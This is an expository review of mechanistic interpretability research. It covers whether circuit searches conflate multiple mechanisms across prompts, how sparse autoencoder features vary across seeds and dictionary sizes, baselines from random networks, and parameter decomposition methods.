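Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, to see what a circuit search returns when a dataset needs two mechanisms. In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in one of them. The researchers ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each task alone and with an equal mixture, keeping 5% of the model's edges each time.

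| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task. The negative score means that the addition circuit did worse at entity binding than the model does with every edge ablated. Yet the mixed circuit is at least as faithful to each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% are in neither. The mixed circuit is largely the two separate circuits merged, but a researcher would have no reason to suspect this from its faithfulness alone.

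All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it does equally well at addition. More than half of the addition circuit was therefore replaceable. A limit of 5% evidently allows enough edges for a second mechanism, and a tighter limit might have exposed the mixture by leaving too few edges for both tasks.

### Variants of a single task

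Rai and colleagues tested whether prompts that researchers group under one task name share a mechanism. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (IOI with three people instead of two), the syntax (passive sentences instead of active ones) or the subject matter (single letters instead of names). They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant if its faithfulness there was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

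| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total pairs, across three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions, but the rest do not necessarily involve rival mechanisms. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe one task. A transfer also counts as a failure if its shortfall is larger than the noise, even when the shortfall is small. The noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the search, which can return a different circuit when run on a fresh sample of the same variant.

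One-way transfer, the most common result, can be explained without separate mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two could not handle three. Adding a third number presumably takes extra steps, and a circuit that includes those steps can also do the simpler sum. The model would then have one mechanism with an optional part. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are much better evidence of separate mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues say. Those pairs also had the lowest median overlap, at 0.45, although the median for pairs that transferred both ways was only 0.54.

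Some of the differences are matters of degree. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first position and the eighth. When circuits change this gradually, there may be no correct number of mechanisms to report. Rai and colleagues cite work by Yoav Gur-Arieh and others that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding. If the model relies on these in proportions that shift along the list, circuits for nearby positions would resemble each other more than circuits for distant ones do.

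### Sorting the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose to sort the prompts into groups before any averaging takes place, and then to run an ordinary search on each group. Their version of the sorting step works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these long lists of marks to 20 numbers per prompt.
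4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering method (*k*-means).

The method sorted a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts for GPT-2 small into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Circuits from the IOI groups worked on IOI prompts and scored near zero on almost all the repeated sequences, and the reverse held for circuits from the repeated-sequence groups. Splitting the prompts at random gave circuits that worked on both tasks, so the separation came from the sorting.

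Within a task, the method did well only on the clearest cases, the seven pairs of variants with no transfer in either direction. For these pairs, between 87% and 100% of the prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random sorting. The resulting circuits divided the prompts cleanly between them in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random splits. For the other pairs, sorting did not consistently beat random splits.

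The researchers also had to set the number of groups within a task themselves, because the program's automatic estimate was too high. *k*-means always returns the requested number of groups, even if the prompts vary smoothly, as the list positions in Qwen seem to. Rai and colleagues therefore treat a group as a hypothesis about a mechanism, which someone still has to test and interpret.

### Families of prompts in IOI

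IOI inputs divide naturally by the order of the names, because the right answer is sometimes the first name mentioned and sometimes the second. Chen and colleagues found separate circuits for the two orders, but each circuit could have succeeded by always copying the name in the same position.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid that problem by tracing what the intact model does on one prompt at a time. Their program, ACC++, starts with a head that attended from one token to another. It breaks the attention score into many small contributions, each written by one earlier component along one direction that the head is sensitive to. It then subtracts the largest ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The subtracted contributions are the signals that made the head attend there. The program then repeats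 the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

In GPT-2 small, the traced circuits fell into two clusters that matched the order of the names, and the wording of the sentence made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. So the circuits for one task can group its prompts differently in different models, and a researcher could not have known the groupings without tracing the circuits.

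The two orders in GPT-2 small share most of their components, including head 9.9, one of the Name Mover Heads that copy the answer, but the signal that determines where this head attends is different. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a feature that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses that feature to locate the name. When the answer is the first name, the head responds to more general cues about repeated structure. A list of components would show one circuit, although the model selects the name in two ways.

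The descriptions of the signals are the weakest part of this evidence. A language model wrote them and another judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test for being interpretable. The clusters do not depend on the descriptions, since Franco and colleagues grouped circuits by their edges and directions. One could still say that GPT-2 small has a single mechanism with a branch in it. If it does, removing the "second item" signal should harm performance more on prompts whose answer comes second.

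The same pattern appeared in mGPT, a multilingual model, on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. The model reused components across languages but often sent language-specific signals between those components.

### Rare and common tokens

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by instead varying how often the prompt's tokens appear in the training data. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors and the same five tokens again, and the model has to produce the target. The procedure is the same whether the tokens are rare or common. They built four sets of prompts from progressively more common tokens, all in lower case and matched for length, and a control set that followed natural frequencies. Running ACDC on three fresh samples of each set in five Pythia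 models gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from the same frequency band differed in their edges almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and two from different bands by 0.366. Across the five models, this gap was reliable but tiny, between 0.013 and 0.032. Most of the variation therefore comes from rerunning the search. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same instability when researchers replace examples with others that mean the same thing.

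Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differing edges did anything specific to their band. They started with a universal core of the edges that appear in the circuits for all five sets of prompts, added one band's own edges, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on the band itself and 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81% transferred.

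The "band-specific" edges were probably less specific than their label suggests. In every model, the gain from these edges on their own band equals the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit. But in a separate analysis, the edges that belong to only one band added almost nothing. The edges in the transfer test therefore seem to include many that several bands share, which would explain why they help everywhere.

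The edges that appear in at least three of the five sets, called the universal core, are better evidence for a common mechanism. In every model above 70 million parameters, these edges alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. If rare tokens needed their own separate edges, the core should have failed on them. The core also fits previous work, which explained copying by heads that attend to the preceding token and pass that information to induction heads. In the billion-parameter model, every head that the researchers labelled as an induction head was in the core.

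They also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, and the model gave the answer belonging to the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. They made the swap at the position where the model makes its prediction, and they report the result for the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in one model and 21 of 24 in another. By then the model has mostly computed its answer. The swap therefore shows that rare and common answers end up in the same format, but it gives little evidence about the steps that led to them.

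#### Whether the tests could have found a difference

Bayat Makou and colleagues had found no specialisation by frequency, so they tested whether their analysis could detect specialisation where it existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a token from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those a direct test confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. In all six, the same analysis found specialisation by rule. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

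This control is useful but easy, because the researchers kept only models in which the two rules used different types of component. It does not show that the analysis would detect two mechanisms that use the same heads. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would look alike. Lists of edges can miss the kind of difference that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where one head receives different signals.

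The scores depend even more on which edges stay active during the test. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Compared with keeping only the chosen edges, this rule inflated the universal core's accuracy by 0.85 in the largest model and 0.22 in the smallest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule adds so many unselected edges that two quite different sets of edges can become nearly the same circuit, and both will appear to work.

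#### How this fits with the variants that failed to transfer

The results differ from those of Rai and colleagues mostly because the two studies changed different things between prompts. Copying a rare token requires the same steps as copying a common one, but finding the eighth object in a list, or tracking three people instead of two, may require different steps.

The two studies also measure transfer differently, and the circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues look less interchangeable when tested directly. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1% on common tokens, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare ones. Rai and colleagues would probably class that as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, since the circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. When they repeated the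 study on subject-verb agreement, rare nouns did not have larger circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. One-way transfer can evidently occur when the prompts differ only in difficulty, so many of the 86 one-way pairs may not involve distinct mechanisms.

### A clash over whether circuits are interchangeable

Mahale, who varied seven analysis settings on IOI, also disputes the idea that discovered circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right 60% of the time, which sounds substantial. But two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

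κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict the other's results.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | How common the tokens were | Seven analysis settings |
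| Task | Copy one token out of the whole vocabulary | Choose between two names |
| Average accuracy of the circuits | 88% to 96% in models above 70M parameters | 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size |
| Agreement on which prompts are right | 78% to 93% in models above 70M parameters | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands | 0.015 |

Differences between the designs would produce some of this gap. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one program, one kind of ablation and one threshold per model, and chose the threshold so that the circuits would work. Many of Mahale's circuits perform little better than chance, and two circuits performing at chance will not agree more often than chance predicts, whatever mechanism the model has.

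Weak circuits cannot fully explain the low kappa, because Mahale's kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, even where accuracy was high. The last row of the table suggests another explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a kappa near zero even for circuits from the same band, which should be the most alike. Two circuits from the same band always come from different samples, and each sample has its own test prompts. If the comparison paired prompts by their position in each list, it compared results on unrelated prompts, and kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were.

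Mahale reused their measures unchanged, and in *Explanation Multiplicity* the random seed determines which prompts are sampled. With five seeds and two styles of wording, only about a tenth of the pairs would share the same prompts. If those pairs had a kappa of 0.15 to 0.27, as circuits from different frequency bands do, and the rest agreed only by chance, the overall kappa would be roughly 0.015 to 0.027. Mahale's figure is at the bottom of that range. This is a conjecture about how the two studies lined up their prompts, but running all the circuits on one common list would easily check it.

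Even a kappa of 0.2 is low, so the claim that circuits are interchangeable also needs qualifying. Circuits from different bands reach similar average accuracy on each other's prompts, but they do not make the same mistakes. When accuracy is near its ceiling, those mistakes may depend on small leftover effects of pruning rather than on the mechanism. Comparing the circuits' intermediate steps would be more informative than either average accuracy or kappa.

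### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

When language models do arithmetic, a single faithful circuit can work differently on almost every input. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They used patching to find a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there.

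At that level the model seems to have one mechanism for arithmetic. The researchers then examined individual neurons in those MLPs and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtraction prompts whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by a given number. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics, and their automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of pattern.

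Two ablation experiments support the account. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on prompts that fit its pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on prompts that did not fit. Losing a constant signal, as in Yavuz's first study, should instead hurt both groups equally. Nikankin and colleagues also predicted from a prompt's numbers alone which neurons it should depend on. Removing those neurons did much more damage than removing the same number from other heuristics.

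The account explains errors less well. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, and the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong. The researchers also chose the types of pattern by looking at the neurons, so a more systematic code could appear to them as a collection of separate rules.

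Other researchers think there is such a code. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the field into those who think language models do arithmetic with an algorithm and those who think they use heuristics. On the algorithmic side, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that models represent numbers as points on a helix. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the models add *a* and *b* by building the helix for *a* + *b* from the helices for *a* and *b*. The two descriptions may be compatible. A neuron that responds to every result ending in a particular digit implements a heuristic, but it also detects a position on a circle with a period of ten.

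Whether the bag counts as one mechanism depends on how one describes it. "Add up the pushes from every pattern that fits" is a single procedure that applies to all the prompts, but the neurons that carry it out change from one prompt to the next, and about 45% of the neurons that matter for each operator matter only for that operator. Averaging over all arithmetic prompts gives the union of these neurons, which would mislead anyone trying to learn why the model got a particular sum wrong.

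### Explaining one prompt at a time

If the parts at work vary this much, one response is to explain single prompts instead of whole tasks. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025 using the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the original model's MLPs and approximates their outputs using a large set of features. These features are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons, and only some are active on any given prompt.

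To explain a prompt, the researchers run the model on it and hold fixed the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream from that run. They also add error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed connection strength. The result is an attribution graph, which the documentation for an open-source version, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, describes as the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on every other feature and on the output. Researchers check the graph by changing feature values in the model and observing whether the output changes as the graph implies. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), the paper on that software, reports tests on models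 with up to 14 billion parameters.

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it avoids the problem of averaging over prompts. But its connection strengths are valid only for the attention patterns of that run. On another prompt the heads attend to different positions, so information follows different routes. The attention patterns are also fixed in the graph, so it cannot explain how they arise. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, that would leave out the decisive step, in which the S-Inhibition Heads reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to the repeated name.

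ACC++ has the opposite gap. It explains why heads attend where they do, but not what caused an MLP to send its signal. Franco and colleagues used it to trace how Gemma-2 2B names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question Anthropic's researchers had also traced in a model of their own. In the Gemma trace, a signal from an MLP in layer 17 leads a head in layer 18 to attend to "Dallas" and carry "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The attribution graph would show which features represent Texas and its capital. Both explanations could be correct for this prompt, but neither shows that the model answers other questions about capitals in the same way.

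### Why the weights are hard to read

The weights are the same for every prompt, so they are the obvious place to look for a description that holds across prompts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also by Anthropic researchers, calls such a description global and compares finding one to reading a computer program. A weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where both appear.

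The obstacle is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A single neuron then takes part in several unrelated features, and its role depends on the context. Translating the weights from neurons into features does not fully remove the problem, because features that share neurons cannot all point in independent directions. Suppose that feature A points along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8), and that a later unit reads the first coordinate to detect A. The unit receives 1 when A is active and 0.6 when B is. A table of the connections between features would list both numbers, but it would not show that the 0.6 is an interference weight, meaning a by-product of packing A and B into the same space.

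On a prompt where B is inactive, an attribution graph leaves that connection out. A global description has to include it, along with every other accidental connection. Ten thousand features in one layer and ten thousand in the next have a hundred million possible connections. Researchers could discard the connections that are rarely active, but they would need to know how often each pair of features is active together, which depends on the prompts as well as the weights.

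Researchers could also build a global account by tracing many prompts and combining the graphs. If they average the graphs over a task, they again assume that the task has one mechanism. They could instead sort the graphs into families first, as Rai and colleagues sort their prompts, but then they would have to decide how different two graphs must be to count as different mechanisms.

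## How the choice of units changes the mechanism that is found

An edge connects two units, so researchers have to divide a network into units before they can look for a circuit, and the division affects what they find. Suppose that two neurons output *h*₁ and *h*₂, and that a later unit reads only their sum. The network does the same arithmetic however we divide it, but the number of edges changes. If the neurons are the units, the circuit has two edges. If the units are the sum, *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the difference, *h*₁ − *h*₂, the circuit has one edge, because the later unit doesn't use the difference.

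Each kind of unit in common use comes with an assumption.

| Unit | What a researcher assumes by using it |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Each coordinate of an MLP's activations means something on its own |
| Attention head | Each head does one job, and no job is spread over several heads |
| Linear direction | The network stores a quantity along a line in activation space, which may cross many neurons |
| Dictionary feature | A layer's activations are sums of a few directions from one long, fixed list |
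| Piece of the weights | The weights are a sum of parts, and the network needs only a few of them on any one input |

Neurons and attention heads are built into the architecture, while researchers have to search for other units. Sharkey and colleagues trace the early focus on neurons to the "Neuron Doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system. But neurons in both brains and artificial networks often respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads.

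### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but for many more that overlap a little. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a later unit can remove by setting negative values to zero. When two features are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works best when few features are active at once.

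Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

Here *x* is the list of the layer's *n* activations, each *f* is a feature's direction, and *m* is much larger than *n*. On any one input, most of the strengths *a* are zero.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns *x* into a list of *m* strengths, *z*. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results, plus a constant, to give a reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises the average of

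‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. λ sets the balance between the two. A popular variant, TopK, replaces the second term with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

This objective does not depend on what later layers do with the activations, so it can favour features that the network does not use. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six dictionary features are enough, with two active for each coloured shape. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only "blue square". If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength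 1, the sum of the strengths falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41), and the reconstruction is just as good. The nine features therefore score better on the objective than the six that the network has.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features if the network has one correct list of features and autoencoders find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights.

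They paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features met this standard. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

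That is far more agreement than chance would produce, because random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But the test is lenient, since two directions with a similarity of 0.7 share only about half of their squared length.

Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in another run responded to characters inside longer words. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, so training bigger autoencoders seems unlikely to produce a single list of features.

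### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 small. Their method, stitching, inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

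"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports that smaller dictionaries leave out features that larger ones contain. A feature's similarity to those in a smaller dictionary predicts fairly well whether adding it will improve that dictionary. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tend to improve it. Of the 1,536 features in the paper's second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match above that threshold among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure".

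Larger dictionaries do not solve the problem, because their features can often be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, to see whether it could build them from a smaller set of 2,304. It represented the feature for Albert Einstein as a combination that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

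The choice of dictionary would change the circuit. Suppose a model uses Einstein's name to predict "Germany". With a smaller dictionary, the circuit might run through a feature for German things, and with a larger one, through a feature for Einstein.

This experiment is weaker evidence that the Einstein feature is not a real unit. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, leaving much of a typical feature unexplained. It also favoured sparse sums, as the first did. Later layers can still use a direction as a single unit even if it is close to a sum of others.

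A pluralist such as Williams, who expects several levels of detail to be useful, can accept differences that come from dictionary size. Differences between seeds are harder to accept, because two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data for the same purpose, do not correspond to different levels of detail or different interests.

### Which features come back

Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of the same size and found matches for 94% of the features, compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. The training method may explain the difference. Leask and colleagues used the sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK and found more overlap when they trained with the penalty.

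To measure the effect of the training method, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained many autoencoders on the activations of one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, and only the random seed varied. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
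|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Every row uses the same network, so the amount of agreement depends heavily on the training method. In this comparison, the methods whose results agreed more from run to run reconstructed the activations less accurately.

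In the TopK dictionaries, a feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs on average. Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

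The features that contribute most are largely the ones that reappear across seeds, which partly addresses the concern about seeds. Some disagreement remains, however. In the TopK dictionaries, 38% of the features were neither stable nor unstable, and with longer training the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. If a layer has 20 features in a single plane, many sets of directions in that plane will reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the seed determines which set the autoencoder finds. They tested this on artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a plane. The autoencoders found the 80 features in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

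In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region. But that region effectively spans about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so runs that share it can still find very different features. In the artificial data, the plane contained 20 correct directions, and the autoencoders could not identify them. Disagreement between runs can therefore mean either that there are no right features or that the method is too weak to find them.

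A reproducible dictionary isn't necessarily correct either. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while JumpReLU and the other two recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Yet JumpReLU was more reproducible than TopK on GPT-2. A method may produce similar dictionaries on each run because it finds the same common features and misses the same rare ones.

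### Features in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier could use the activations to predict this better than chance.

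Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

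Features found in a random network can still be genuine, because a random layer can pass on structure that was already in the text. If an activation is a sum of feature directions *f* with strengths *a*, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives a sum with the same strengths and new directions *Wf*. When Heap and colleagues destroyed the structure in the text by giving every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. A feature for the word "lion" in an untrained network carries information about lions, but this doesn't show that the network learned the feature or uses it.

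Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words. The average description score did not reflect this difference.

*The Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to *B* randomised copies of the network and calculates

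*p* = (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

The experiments on BERT used 20 random copies, so the smallest possible *p* was 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy matched the trained network, *p* would rise to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted a review's sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. The middle layers did significantly better than the copies at predicting parts of speech.

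The sentiment result shows that the classifier's success was not evidence of learning, though BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The classifier used activations averaged over a whole sentence, and even random layers probably preserve enough information about which words occurred to predict the sentiment.

Beating random networks is "a very low bar", as *The Dead Salmons* concedes, and two incompatible explanations of a trained network could both clear it. Still, some measures pass this test and others fail. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed, but automatic descriptions of the features still scored well. So the agreement between seeds in the trained model reflects something the model learned. Flexible alignment maps, which are used to match an algorithm to a network, fail the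 same kind of check because they also fit untrained models.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. Working mainly with Gemma-2-2B, they set either the features' directions or the patterns that activate the features to random values, froze them, and trained the rest of the autoencoder. In a third version, each direction could move as long as its similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted editing of the model's answers, while ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

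The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with another direction that fits the data better. Even so, the usual tests barely distinguish learned units from largely arbitrary ones, so passing them is poor evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own units.

*The Dead Salmons* attributes such failures to underspecified questions. It treats an interpretability task as a choice of which questions an explanation must answer, which forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. Once a researcher has made these choices, the best explanation is a matter of fact, and there may be only one. Choosing units means choosing the forms an explanation may take. On this account, researchers get a unique decomposition by adopting a stricter criterion.

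### Splitting the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, take their criterion from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of the data is the best one. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, they argue, but needlessly long. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, divides the weights instead of the activations. It treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and looks for components, which are lists of the same length, with three properties:

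- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little machinery as possible, measured by the rank of its matrices.

A rank-one matrix responds to only one direction in its input, and its output always lies along one direction. For each input, the program uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and runs the network with only the most important ones. It then adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the original output.

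Suppose a layer copies its two inputs unchanged. We can split its weights into one piece that copies the first input and another that copies the second, or into one piece that copies the average of the inputs and another that copies each input's difference from that average. In both splits, the pieces have rank one and add up to the original weights. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one piece at a time, while the second needs both. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. The weights allow both splits, so a criterion that favours using fewer pieces per input depends on the data to select one. If all input directions were equally common, the criterion would not favour either split.

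*Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports that its method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error. Its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), keeps the three properties and uses them to define mechanisms: if components have them, "we say that they comprise the network's *mechanisms*". Someone with a different measure of simplicity could therefore define a different set of mechanisms for the same weights.

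Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into rank-one pieces and estimated which pieces the model needs at each position in a text. The model must give nearly the same output when they remove the unneeded pieces in any combination and to any degree. They tested this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

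The requirement makes it hard to split a mechanism into ever narrower parts. Suppose a layer uses two pieces, and the program replaced them with a hundred, each tailored to a single kind of input. On any given input, the other 99 would have to be harmless whether present or absent. But many of them respond to similar directions, so they would be active too, and leaving them in would make the output too large.

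When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. The nearly constant number of pieces is the best evidence so far that the network determines the size of a decomposition, rather than the number of pieces the researcher makes available. But it does not prove that the same pieces are found each time, and it holds only under one criterion, a weighted sum of five terms. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their choice of terms is the best one.

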